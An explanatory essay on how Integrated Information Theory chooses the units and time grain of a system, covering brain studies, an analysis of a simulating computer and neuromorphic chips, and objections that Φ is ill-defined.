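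Milinkovic and colleagues estimated the activity of 46 brain regions from the scalp recordings. They then searched for sets of two to nine macro variables, each a weighted combination of all 46 signals, that depended as little as possible on the individual regions. They ran the search 100 times for each number of variables, each time from a random starting point.

Under propofol and xenon, the macro variables were more independent than in wakefulness at every scale, which counts as more emergence. Under ketamine, they were less independent. If emergence tracked consciousness, it should have fallen under propofol and xenon, and Milinkovic and colleagues warn against equating the two. In wakefulness, many of the 100 searches found the same macro variables, but under propofol and xenon the searches found many different ones. Ketamine caused no reliable overall change of this kind.

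The groups are small, and the evidence for differences between drugs is limited. In direct comparisons, the only reliable difference in effect on independence was between xenon and ketamine, and no two drugs differed reliably in how much they scattered the solutions.

Measures of joint information instead tend to fall when consciousness is reduced. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (2025) applies one such measure to recordings from 128 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's right hemisphere. The measure was higher in wakefulness than in sleep or under sedation. The analysis averages over pairs of electrodes and does not compare scales.

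| Study | What varied | Scale found |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and Tsuchiya, flies | time step | none for Φ; about 5 ms for one ratio |
| Yang and colleagues, human fMRI | number of macro variables | one during a film, seven at rest |
| Milinkovic and colleagues, human EEG | number of macro variables, from two to nine | no single scale |

These studies do not agree on a scale, but their results don't contradict one another because the researchers searched along different dimensions. Yang and colleagues' fMRI scans are about two seconds apart, roughly 70 times the suggested update grain for minicolumns. Milinkovic and colleagues' method allows several macro variables to coexist at several scales. None of the three studies compares neurons with minicolumns.

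### Proxies for Φ

The best-known brain measure inspired by IIT is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the EEG response and calculate how diverse it is. In an awake person, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform, so PCI is reliably lower. Clinicians use PCI to assess patients with brain injuries.

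Barrett and colleagues argue that measures like PCI are only proxies for Φ, though people often describe them as approximations. For one quantity to approximate another, both must have a definite value and there must be a limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, and physicists can calculate the largest possible error. A country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living, because the two tend to go together but no formula connects them. Barrett and colleagues hold that Φ has no definite value for a brain, because brain activity depends on earlier states as well as the present one, so PCI cannot approximate it.

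They add that such measures capture at most two of IIT's six axioms, usually integration and the variety of possible states. When researchers tried several proposed proxies for Φ on simple simulated systems, the same change to a system often raised one proxy and lowered another. PCI's success is also compatible with weaker versions of IIT and arguably with rival theories of consciousness.

Leung and Tsuchiya's study is unusual because they used the actual formula for Φ. Their values are exact for the small tables they constructed from pairs of channels, but those tables are not the TPM of a fly's brain, so the values are also proxies for the fly's integrated information.

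A proxy's success at comparing states of consciousness gives little assurance that it can be used to choose a grain. Researchers have checked PCI by comparing wakefulness with sleep and anaesthesia at one fixed scale of recording. Choosing a grain would require comparing descriptions of the same brain in the same state. In the fly data, for example, skipping and downsampling both gave lower Φ under anaesthesia, but they gave opposite results for which time step had the most Φ.

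One could check a proxy by applying it to simulated networks small enough to calculate φ_s exhaustively, and seeing whether both peak at the same grain. Leung and Tsuchiya's simulations are a step toward this, although they compared Φ with a known delay and not with the result of a full search over macro units. A proxy that works in networks of a few units might still fail in a brain.

Each instrument also covers a limited range of scales. Scalp EEG can follow changes over a few milliseconds but blurs together the activity of very many neurons, while electrodes that record single neurons sample only a tiny part of the brain. A measure that peaks within either range might therefore have a higher peak outside it.

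The stimulation experiment could still rule out some candidate grains. If people could feel a change in the timing of a few spikes within one minicolumn while everything else stayed the same, minicolumns with a step of 30 milliseconds would be a poor candidate. But IIT would still be compatible with a finer grain, because the minicolumn grain was never derived from the theory. The experiment would test IIT's rule for choosing a grain only if someone had first worked out, without using people's reports, which grain has the highest φ_s.

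## What grain do these measures give for a computer chip?

A chip's grain should be easier to calculate than a brain's, because engineers know what every part of a chip does. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) point out that one can derive an artificial system's transition probability matrix (TPM) from its design, without recording its activity. The search over units and grains is still far too large for a commercial processor, but it is feasible for a very small computer.

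### The levels of a computer

Suppose a processor with a 3-gigahertz clock runs a simulation of a patch of cortex. One could describe it at any of these levels:

| Level | Units | States | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | single transistors | conducting or not | picoseconds |
| Logic gate | small groups of transistors | 0 or 1 | about ten picoseconds |
| Clock cycle | registers and memory cells | the bits they hold at each tick | a third of a nanosecond |
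| Machine instruction | registers and memory locations | numbers | one or more clock cycles |
| Program variable | a named quantity, such as a voltage | any number the format allows | one pass through the program's main loop |
| Simulated neuron | the variables that describe one neuron | firing or silent | one simulated millisecond |

The hardware sets the time step at the first three levels, and the program sets it at the last two. If updating one neuron takes 1,000 clock cycles and the program updates a million neurons one after another, one simulated millisecond takes a billion cycles, or a third of a second. The levels also differ in the number of states. A 32-bit variable can take about 4.3 billion values, but a unit in IIT must have exactly two states, so one would first have to sort those values into "on" and "off".

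### A computer that simulates four gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small target system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, with a computer that simulates it. The computer has 117 gates and a conventional stored-program design. Four data registers hold the present state of the simulation, and the program encodes the target's transition probability matrix (TPM). A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the present state with the program to produce the next state. Buffers hold the next state until the clock signals the data registers to load it.

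The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step, and its data registers keep their values in the meantime. Otherwise, the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely, so they are functionally equivalent. Analysis at the finest grain gives very different results for them.

| | Four gates | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| φ_s of the whole system | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | one, containing all four gates | 24 small ones |
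| Φ | high for the system's size | 6 or less for each complex |

Φ is the sum of the integrated information in all the distinctions and relations that a complex specifies, and IIT 4.0 treats this sum as the complex's amount of consciousness. Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the system's states. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Only what exists can cause* that memory registers and the clock have a φ_s above zero, but that their structures are unrelated to the four gates. They conclude that the computer as a whole exists only for its users, as a useful aggregate.

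The 117 gates have about 10³⁵ subsets, too many to check one by one. The computer routes its signals through a few central parts, and these bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the calculation. The bottlenecks also help explain why the machine has no large complex, as does the clock. In a conventional design, the clock drives other parts and receives nothing back from them, which is enough to make φ_s zero for the whole machine.

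Findlay and colleagues also had the computer simulate a second target, to check whether the result depends on what the computer simulates. This target has four units that follow Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Its cause-effect structure is very different from the first target's, but the computer's structures stay simple and stereotyped. Systems with the same function can therefore have different structures, and one machine can change its function while its structure hardly changes.

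Much smaller systems can also have the same function but different structures. Albantakis and colleagues describe networks of three units that produce the same outputs and share the same global state-transition diagram. One has a Φ of 21.01, and another has the same φ_s but a lower Φ because it specifies fewer distinctions.

These calculations concern small machines. Marshall and colleagues argue that the result extends in principle to larger ones, because the design can be enlarged until it simulates any system and will still have the features that fragment it. Tononi and colleagues likewise hold that the size of the computer does not matter. This argument from the architecture is reasonable, but it is easier to make for the whole machine than for its parts. A one-way clock brings φ_s to zero for any system that contains both the clock and the parts it drives, however large the machine is,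 but it does not limit φ_s for sets of gates that exclude the clock. Commercial processors contain many feedback loops, such as the circuits that use the results of earlier instructions to schedule later ones. To extend the result to the parts of these processors, one would have to show that none of these loops forms a large complex.

### Coarser descriptions of the same machine

Because a coarser grain might still give the computer a high φ_s, Marshall and colleagues consider logic gates, registers and processing units as candidates for black boxes. They report that the computer fails to reproduce the target's cause-effect structure at macro grains too. They argue that its intrinsic units do not correspond to the parts that matter for the simulation, and that the bottlenecks prevent a complex with a high Φ. The proposal contains no φ_s values for the macro descriptions, so the claim depends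 on these two reasons.

Four gates can go through 2³² sequences of states in eight updates, and the number of ways to sort these sequences into "on" and "off" has about 1.3 billion digits. That is too many to search exhaustively, so any conclusion about all macro grains of the computer needs a general proof about machines of this design.

The 2025 revision of φ_s gives every deterministic system a φ_s of zero, including both the four-gate target and the computer that simulates it. Macro units cannot help, because their constituents must themselves have a φ_s above zero. If the current search procedure uses the revised formula, the target loses its complex and the contrast between the two systems disappears. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both systems in future work.

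Real circuits make occasional errors, and under the revised formula the best time step for an isolated memory cell depends on its error rate. Suppose a cell flips by accident once in a billion clock cycles and nothing rewrites it. Its φ_s over one cycle is only about 10⁻⁹, but it rises with a longer step, as it does for any very reliable unit under this formula. It peaks when the step is about 360 million cycles long, which is 0.12 seconds on a 3-gigahertz chip. A more reliable cell would have a longer best step. In 2014, Tononi and Koch suspected that a computer would break up into many small complexes at the very fast timescale of its clock. That fits the IIT 4.0 formula, under which a single cell's φ_s is highest over one update, but the revised formula can give a much longer best step.

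### Why a program variable is not a unit

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it. The computer itself is as real as a brain, so they would analyze its physical components and ignore the simulated neurons. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) likewise hold that a simulation is virtual and has no causal structure of its own, whatever software the computer runs.

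Comparing software to a simulated star and calling it virtual does not explain why the memory cells that hold a program variable could not be a single unit in IIT. A simulated star has no stellar mass at any grain, but a variable is a pattern of charge in memory cells, and changing that pattern changes what the machine does next. IIT also allows one unit to consist of many physical parts spread over many updates.

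The better explanation is that the 32 memory cells storing one number fail the test for macro units, which requires them to have more φ_s together than any valid system inside them. Each cell only keeps its own bit, so the cells do not influence one another. Cutting the set into separate cells therefore loses nothing, and its φ_s is zero, whereas a single perfect cell has a φ_s of 1 under the IIT 4.0 formula.

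One could try to make a program variable a macro unit by grouping the memory cells that store it with the circuits that read it, do arithmetic on it and write the result back. These circuits connect the cells, but they also connect the cells of thousands of other variables, and a micro unit can contribute to only one macro unit in a system. A macro unit also needs a definite set of constituents, but a variable has no fixed place in the hardware. The processor copies it between main memory and registers, and the operating system may move it.

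A simulated neuron fails for the same reasons, because it consists of several such variables and the instructions that update them. These failures depend on how the machine carries out the simulation, not on how accurate the simulation is, so a different machine running the same model might do better.

### Black boxes over many clock cycles

Black-boxing seems the most promising way to recover a simulated system from the hardware. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues showed that black boxes spanning several updates can raise Φ in small circuits. In the 117-gate computer, one could try one box for each of the four simulated gates. Each box would contain one data register and have an update grain of eight. Its state would be the register's value after the eight updates.

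If one follows the computer for eight updates from the right point in the clock's cycle, the registers reproduce the target's transitions exactly. But the current method does not build a macro TPM this way, because it has to assign each influence to a macro unit. The four simulated gates share one multiplexer, which can contribute to only one of the macro units.

If the multiplexer is in R's box, the other registers can influence R, because the method keeps all the inputs to R's own parts when it calculates R's next state. When it calculates Q's next state, however, it replaces the inputs to R's parts with noise, so P cannot influence Q through the multiplexer, even though the simulated P influences the simulated Q. Putting the multiplexer in another register's box causes the same problem for the registers outside that box, and leaving it out of all four boxes blocks every influence that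 passes through it. In each case, the macro TPM differs from the target's.

This reasoning uses only the rules for constructing the TPM. It supports the claim that the computer does not replicate its target, but it does not show whether some other grouping, unrelated to the simulation, has a high φ_s. The result could also change from one clock update to the next, since the search starts over at each of the eight updates in a simulated step.

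A machine with a separate lookup circuit for each simulated gate would avoid the sharing problem. Each circuit could belong to the box of the gate it updates, while still receiving inputs from the other registers. The boxes would still have to be integrated internally and free of one-way parts, and the system would need a higher φ_s than any overlapping candidate. According to IIT, the same calculation might therefore produce different experiences, or none, depending on whether the machine uses one lookup circuit four times or has four separate circuits.

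### What causal emergence implies

In Hoel's revised theory, a computer's circuitry, machine code and operating system can each contribute causally. A chip's gates are nearly deterministic, so most of the gain at coarser scales would have to come from reduced degeneracy, as in the 2013 network of six AND gates.

Software appears as a scale only if the analysis treats the program carefully. A computer can store the complete transition table of a four-gate system in 64 bits, with four next values for each of 16 states. To calculate EI for the computer's four data registers, an experimenter sets them to each of their 16 states and averages over the rest of the machine, including the stored table. If every table is equally likely, each next state is equally likely whatever the registers held before, so EI is zero.

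The simulated system reappears if the experimenter holds the program fixed, which Hoel's 2016 list of modelling operations permits. Its EI can then reach 4 bits. The full micro description has an EI of at least 64 bits, because every stored bit persists from one update to the next. The simulated gates would therefore never be selected under the 2013 theory, but under the revised theory they could contribute alongside the circuitry.

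For a chip, as for a brain, such a contribution does not show whether the system is conscious, since a spreadsheet or a payroll system could contribute in the same way. Causal emergence theory also depends only on the TPM between states of the whole system, not on how those states divide into units. The three-unit networks of Albantakis and colleagues share a state-transition diagram, so they have the same EI, but IIT assigns them different experiences.

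### The functionalist reply

According to functionalism, consciousness depends on a system's functional organization, so a computer with the right organization would be conscious. A functionalist can accept all of Findlay and colleagues' calculations and still reject their conclusion. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that IIT describes causal structure using probabilistic automata, systems whose present state fixes the probabilities of their next state, and that conventional computers can implement such automata. IIT's objection to the computer is therefore not about which computations it can perform. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of IIT, notes that Tononi and Koch deny consciousness to the computer even if its program simulates a human brain perfectly.

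A functionalist has to say what it takes for a machine to have an organization, rather than merely be described as having one. With enough freedom in labelling, one can read almost any computation into almost any physical process. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss a single voltage trace that one could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock prices. They accept that such labels cannot ground consciousness, but they deny that all computational organization consists of labels. Calling a transistor's voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens the next gate is a fact about the device.

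Ma and Kanai propose two necessary conditions for consciousness. First, the relevant property must belong to the system regardless of how anyone labels it, so it must survive a relabelling of the system's variables, just as swapping the axes leaves a triangle's angles unchanged. Second, the property must consist of a causal organization whose variables constrain one another, which shows in how the system responds to intervention. Neither condition suffices for consciousness, and Ma and Kanai do not claim that any particular machine is conscious.

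In the 117-gate computer, if an experimenter changes the register for P at the start of a simulated step, the four registers change eight updates later exactly as the target's gates would. This holds for all 16 states of the registers, so the computer does more than pass through a sequence that happens to match the target. A functionalist can therefore say that the target's organization is really present in the computer, at the grain of registers and simulated steps.

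A critic can reply that the organization differs at a finer grain, where every influence passes through one multiplexer. The dispute is then about which grain counts. Ma and Kanai recognize that a system may simulate a causal process at one level without having the causal organization that matters at another. They hold that the system's own dynamics must select the grain, and mention EI and IIT's exclusion postulate as two ways of doing so. These criteria could favour different grains. Someone who adopts exclusion accepts IIT's rule for choosing the grain, and with it most of the case against the computer. Someone who adopts the highest EI would not get the simulated gates either, as the 64-bit example shows. A functionalist who wants to defend the simulated level needs a third criterion and an argument for it.

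One candidate is the grain that accounts for what the system does and reports. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a principle of this kind, that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if their experience faded or vanished without their being able to notice. This challenges IIT, since a device might have the same inputs and outputs as a neuron but a different internal structure, which could change the winning grain. But the argument shows only that reports would not reveal a change in experience, which defenders of IIT can accept.

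*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a second paper from that year on this form of functionalism, is also about simulation. It cites both Findlay and colleagues' study and the unfolding argument of 2019. According to that argument, a feedforward network can replace a network with feedback and give the same outputs. The two networks would make identical reports, so no experiment based on reports could confirm IIT's claim that only one of them is conscious. Albantakis and Tononi accept that such a replacement is possible, since a theorem of computer science implies that machines without feedback can in general perform any computation, though not always practically. They take this as evidence that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness.

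*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies on IIT's behalf that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while a substitute system that only produces the same reports could not. This explains why one might trust a person's reports more than a machine's, but it cannot settle whether the machine has an experience, because saying that the check is missing already assumes that it has none. The evidence for IIT's conclusion about computers therefore has to come from people, in whom researchers can test whether the theory's rule for choosing units and grains matches experience.

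### Hardware wired like a brain

IIT does not require biological material. Albantakis and Tononi write that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human being if it met all the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. IIT's conclusion about conventional computers is based on their architecture, which is modular and full of bottlenecks. IIT similarly explains why the cerebellum does not seem necessary for consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. Its circuits run mostly in one direction and interact little across modules.

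Neuromorphic computers are more like the cortex than conventional computers are, because they process signals in parallel, communicate through brief events like nerve impulses, and adapt locally. Marshall and colleagues think that neuromorphic and quantum computers might support complexes with a high Φ, but they present this as a question for research. Tononi and colleagues exclude both kinds of machine from their claim that the result for computers does not depend on size.

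The 2025 proposal is for a test in which researchers would model a neuromorphic computer, program it to reproduce the behaviour of a small target system, and search for complexes across units and grains. They expect one of three outcomes: hardly any cause-effect structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated function, or a rich structure that matches the target's. They suggest BrainScaleS, a platform with analogue circuits for neurons, as a practical way to build such simulations.

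The calculations will be harder than for the 117-gate computer, because a neuromorphic machine lacks the bottlenecks that made shortcuts possible. Marshall and colleagues plan to sample possible states and cuts, estimate φ_s with a margin of error, and check the estimates against exact values in small networks.

A neuromorphic chip may lack the physical wiring that IIT requires. Some digital neuromorphic chips use one circuit to update many artificial neurons in turn, which recreates the sharing problem of the multiplexer. Giving each neuron its own circuit would remove that problem, but the chip would still need to have its highest φ_s at the grain of whole neurons. Each artificial neuron contains many transistors, and a small feedback loop inside it might have more φ_s than the neuron as a whole. In that case the neuron could not be a macro unit, no matter how closely the connections between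 neurons matched those in a brain.

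## Is the search well defined for real physical matter?

Every value of φ_s given so far comes from a model with a short list of two-state units and a known transition probability matrix (TPM). No brain or commercial chip comes with either. A real system could have a winning grain that nobody can calculate, or the formula might not give the system any value. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue that the formula does fail to give a value, and they treat this as separate from the difficulty of the computation. Their argument was about Φ in IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, and Barrett and colleagues extended it to φ_s in 2026.

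### Memory that appears when states are merged

The four-state cycle moves from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gave the odd-even description, which is Markovian. Suppose we instead merge 1 with 2 as "early" and 3 with 4 as "late", so that the labels repeat early, early, late, late. This description is not Markovian, although the cycle is, because the next label depends on the previous label as well as the current one. Early after late means state 1, so early comes next. Early after early means state 2, so late comes next.

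The formula for φ_s needs the probability of the next state given only the present one. When the present state is "early", that probability depends on how often the system is in state 1 rather than state 2, which the merged description does not specify. IIT takes a maximum over all grainings, so Barrett and Mediano hold that a single graining with memory makes the result undefined. They cite evidence of memory in brain activity at many levels, from the EEG down to the currents through membrane channels.

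Marshall and colleagues set a macro state by giving equal weight to every micro sequence that fits it. Under this rule, "early" means state 1 half the time and state 2 half the time, so the next label is early with probability 1/2. The rule gives every grouping of a finite Markovian system a macro TPM. Even their smallest example depends on it, because α has memory too. α comes on with probability 0.0030 if it has only just gone off and about 0.0025 if it has been off for a long time, because the mixture of 00, 01 and 10 that makes up "off" differs between the two cases. The macro TPM gives 0.0028 in both cases, and α gets a definite φ_s.

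Every entry in the macro TPM for early and late is 1/2, so φ_s is zero even though the sequence of labels is perfectly regular. A modeller would normally add the previous label to the state, which here recovers the original four states, but a unit in IIT can have only two states.

The rule also assumes that the micro level is Markovian. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, note that physicists define a system's state so that it and the laws of motion determine the system's later course. A complete description at the finest level should therefore be Markovian, which supports IIT in principle. But a model of recorded neurons leaves out most of what influences them and has no finer states to average over.

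Without a finer level, the analyst has to assign weights to the past directly. Barrett and Mediano consider making every history of the last k states equally likely and letting k grow. This can give weight to histories that never happen. For example, the cycle produces only four of the eight possible sequences of three labels, so the analyst would have to decide what follows three "early" labels in a row. Barrett and Mediano also argue that the method fails for non-ergodic systems, whose statistics never stabilize.

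Their example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. A unit is on if the number is above a threshold and off otherwise. The chance that the unit stays on depends on how far above the threshold the number is likely to be, but no uniform distribution covers infinitely many positions. If we allow only the first N positions above the threshold and weight them equally, the chance is 1 − 1/(2N), because only the lowest position can lead back across. That is 0.75 for two positions, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. As N grows, the chance approaches 1, which would describe a unit that never switches off, but this walk is certain to cross back eventually.

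Kleiner and Tull propose a different repair for IIT 3.0. They fix the state of one part of the system, average over the states of the rest, and follow the probabilities for another part through time, using the limit in the distant future for effects and in the distant past for causes. They also mention using the present rate of change or a fixed interval. They do not find these definitions satisfying as a general version of IIT, and small examples show why. After enough updates, the two-unit system is in state 00 about 88 percent of the time whatever state it started in, so under the limit definition its present state would have no specific effect. The four-state cycle never settles, so it has no limit. A fixed interval avoids both results but again requires choosing a time step.

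Barrett and colleagues add that the repair still requires predicting the future of one part when nothing is known about the present state of another. Assigning probabilities to that present state is not enough if the dynamics also depend on earlier states. This objection applies to a system with memory at its finest level, but not to one whose memory comes only from merging.

### Which level is the finest?

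Albantakis and colleagues assume a finite number of states, discrete time steps, and units whose next states are independent of one another given the present state of the whole. Ideally, the units are the smallest that anyone can observe and manipulate, so that nothing is left out. The result of the search can depend on whether they are the smallest.

Starting too coarsely can lead an investigator to accept a unit that a finer analysis would exclude, as the two-unit system shows in state 01. An investigator who starts from A and B finds, as before, that A alone is the complex, with a φ_s of 0.235. An investigator whose instrument registers only whether both units are on would treat α as a micro unit and give it a φ_s of 0.788. In state 00, both would choose α at an update grain of one.

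Even people who agree on the finest states may disagree about how to divide them into units. The four states of the cycle can be written as two binary units in more than one way:

| State of the cycle | First coding (A, B) | Second coding (H, L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 01 | 01 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |

In the first coding, A takes B's previous value and B takes the opposite of A's. Each unit depends on the other, and φ_s is above zero under the IIT 4.0 formula. The second coding is ordinary binary counting, in which L flips at every step whatever H is. Influence therefore runs only from L to H, and φ_s is zero for the pair. Both codings describe the same four transitions, and in both the units satisfy the independence assumption.

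A defender of IIT can answer that units are whatever an experimenter can set separately. In a real circuit, those are particular wires, so nobody is free to recode them. This is a good answer for circuits but is harder to apply to the basic constituents of matter. Physicists can describe an ideal vibrating string by the position of each short segment or by the strength of each harmonic. Neighbouring segments pull on one another, while each harmonic evolves independently, so the string looks integrated when divided into segments but not when divided into harmonics. IIT would need a reason to prefer segments, perhaps that interventions act at particular places.

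### Continuous quantities, fields and quantum systems

Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in physics, including general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields in continuous time. Space and time may be discrete at the Planck scale, far below anything observable, but IIT does not base its discrete units on that possibility.

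Equal weighting is hard to apply to continuous quantities. One could spread probability evenly over a voltage with exact upper and lower limits, but Barrett and Mediano note that a neuron's membrane potential has no such limits, and no uniform probability distribution covers an unbounded range. Sorting the voltage into a finite set of labels would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to justify the labels and show that integrated information stays bounded as the labels become finer.

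Kleiner and Tull reply that physical systems have a natural measure of volume, such as length on a line, which can stand in for the uniform distribution. Where the total volume is infinite, they average over a "sufficiently large" region. The random walk shows that the size of this region can affect the answer. Even with exact limits, a uniform distribution depends on which quantity is treated as uniform. Suppose a capacitor's voltage lies between zero and some maximum. If all voltages are equally likely, the voltage is above half the maximum with probability 0.5. If all energies are equally likely, the probability is 0.75, because energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Classical mechanics does have a preferred measure, volume in the space of positions and momenta, because the motion preserves it. That may answer the objection for complete mechanical descriptions, but it does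 not determine how a neuroscientist should weight voltages.

In continuous time, there may also be no grain with the highest φ_s, and whether there is one can depend on a detail of the formula. Suppose an isolated unit flips between two states at random, once a second on average. Under the IIT 4.0 formula, its φ_s is 0.998 for a step of one millisecond and keeps rising toward 1 as the step shrinks, without reaching it, so no step has the highest value. Under the revised formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, φ_s peaks at a step of about 0.36 seconds.

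Barrett and colleagues would rebuild IIT around fields, especially the electromagnetic field, which can form complex configurations and which neurons help produce. They also suggest calculating everything from the present configuration, without reference to past or future states, which would remove the problem of memory. Barrett and Mediano observe that if such a formula existed, nobody would need to compare grainings of states or components. But the formula does not exist yet, and adopting a measure of structure at one instant would mean abandoning much of IIT's claim that existence consists of causal power.

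Quantum mechanics raises a separate problem for the assumption that units update independently. Measurements on two entangled particles can always agree even though each result is random. Multiplying the separate probabilities would predict agreement only half the time. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, extend the idea of independence to allow for entanglement. They rewrite IIT 4.0's measure of intrinsic information using density matrices, which represent quantum states, and apply it to systems such as quantum logic gates.

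Their extension covers discrete systems with finitely many dimensions. It evaluates the integrated information of a mechanism, a subset of a system, rather than φ_s, which determines the grain. They consider it an open question whether IIT as a theory of consciousness is compatible with quantum mechanics. An earlier quantum version by Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti, which Kleiner and Tull include in their framework, replaces the uniform distribution with the maximally mixed quantum state. This handles a continuum of states naturally, but the maximally mixed state exists only in finitely many dimensions, so it does not exist for a field, which has infinitely many.

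### More candidates than anyone can check

Even if the finest level is settled and finite, the number of possible macro units makes the search difficult. For n constituents and an update grain of τ, there are 2^(2^(τn)) − 2 possible mappings, a number that grows very fast with n and τ.

| Constituents (n) | Updates (τ) | Mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | about 10⁷⁷ |
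| 10 | 1 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 100 | 30 | a number with about 4 × 10⁹⁰² digits |

The third row describes one half of the eight-unit black-box example. A computer that tested a billion mappings a second would need more than 10⁵⁰ times the age of the universe to finish. The last row describes the minicolumn of 100 neurons over 30 milliseconds. Each candidate also requires its own calculation of integrated information, and according to Barrett and Mediano, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the number of components.

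The winning grain can still be well defined when no one can compute it, because a finite list of numbers always has a highest value. Barrett and Mediano accept that a physical system might have a maximum that no outside observer could compute. The argument requires a finite list, but the update grain τ can be any whole number, so even a few units give infinitely many candidates unless something limits τ. In that case, someone would have to prove that a maximum exists, because an infinite list can lack one, as the flipping unit in continuous time shows.

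Mathematical bounds can sometimes replace the search. Under the IIT 4.0 formula, a single two-state unit cannot have a φ_s above 1, whatever its constituents, mapping or update grain. The macro descriptions of the four-unit and eight-unit systems have φ_s values of 1.004 and 1.118, so each exceeds every one-unit description of the same system, including the 10⁷⁷ that are too many to test. Such bounds for larger systems would help the theory more than faster computers would. They would still have to account for the condition on macro units, which can exclude a candidate with a high φ_s because of something inside one of its units.

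### One value or several?

IIT repeatedly selects whatever has the highest or lowest value, so its definition may not give a single answer when several options tie. This happened in IIT 3.0, for example with a two-input OR gate. If the gate is on, at least one input was on, so each input was on with probability 2/3 instead of the 1/2 expected by chance. IIT 3.0 selects the set of inputs that is the gate's most integrated cause, but its measure gives 1/6 for each input alone and 1/6 for both together. Calculating Φ then requires a further rule to break the tie, and different choices can lead to different values.

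Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, wrote an algorithm that computes every value of Φ that the definition in IIT 3.0 allows for a given system. They conclude that Φ has no unique value. They also find that, for many systems, some of the permitted values imply consciousness and others imply its absence, so IIT 3.0 does not determine whether those systems are conscious.

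Barrett and Mediano raise a related problem about distance. IIT 3.0 compares two probability distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. This requires a distance between any two states. If two states differ by 1 in each of two components, the distance between them could be 2 (the sum of the differences), 1.41 (the straight line) or 1 (the largest difference). Kleiner and Tull suggest that the distances should reflect how similar the corresponding experiences feel, and they think this is feasible for colours. This might help calibrate the theory in people, but it gives no independent guidance for a system whose experience is in question.

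IIT 4.0 answers much of this. Albantakis and colleagues replace the old comparison with a measure of intrinsic information, which they describe as the only one consistent with the postulates. This measure compares the probabilities of one selected state, so it needs no distances between states. IIT 4.0 also sets the grain by φ_s before identifying each mechanism's causes, so ties like the OR gate's no longer affect the choice of grain. Ties between cuts and between whole systems can still occur, and the theory has rules for both.

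The claim of uniqueness is harder to accept now that *Intrinsic cause-effect power* has revised the formula for φ_s, which changes the winner in the two-unit system. Both formulas come from the same research group and the same postulates. Even if a proof correctly shows that only one measure satisfies a set of mathematical conditions, people can still dispute whether those conditions express the postulates. Barrett and colleagues say that even a well-defined version of IIT would need a demonstration that no other algorithm fits the axioms.

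### A table that nobody will have

IIT's proponents concede much of the practical criticism. Since nobody will know the full microphysical TPM, Marshall and colleagues offer their principles only as a guide to likely candidates, "at the expense of many assumptions and approximations". They also treat the TPM as constant only for convenience.

The search procedure relies on a constant micro TPM. To find the TPM of a macro unit with an update grain of 30, it multiplies probabilities from the same micro TPM over 30 updates. If the TPM changes at each update, the calculation needs 30 tables, and the later ones may depend on the states the system passes through. At a coarser level, for example, a neural system's TPM changes as synapses strengthen when neurons fire together. One could keep a single constant table by treating the synaptic strengths as further units, but this changes the list of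 units and therefore the candidates for the winning grain.

Albantakis and colleagues similarly accept that a causal model will in practice be neither complete nor built from the smallest units, but will capture "the relevant features of what we are trying to explain and predict". This standard is sensible for most sciences, but it lets the investigator's purposes decide where to begin a search for the grain that exists from the system's own perspective. Nobody has shown how far the winner in such a model can differ from the winner at the finest level, though the example of the two investigators who disagree about state 01 shows that the winner can be a different unit.
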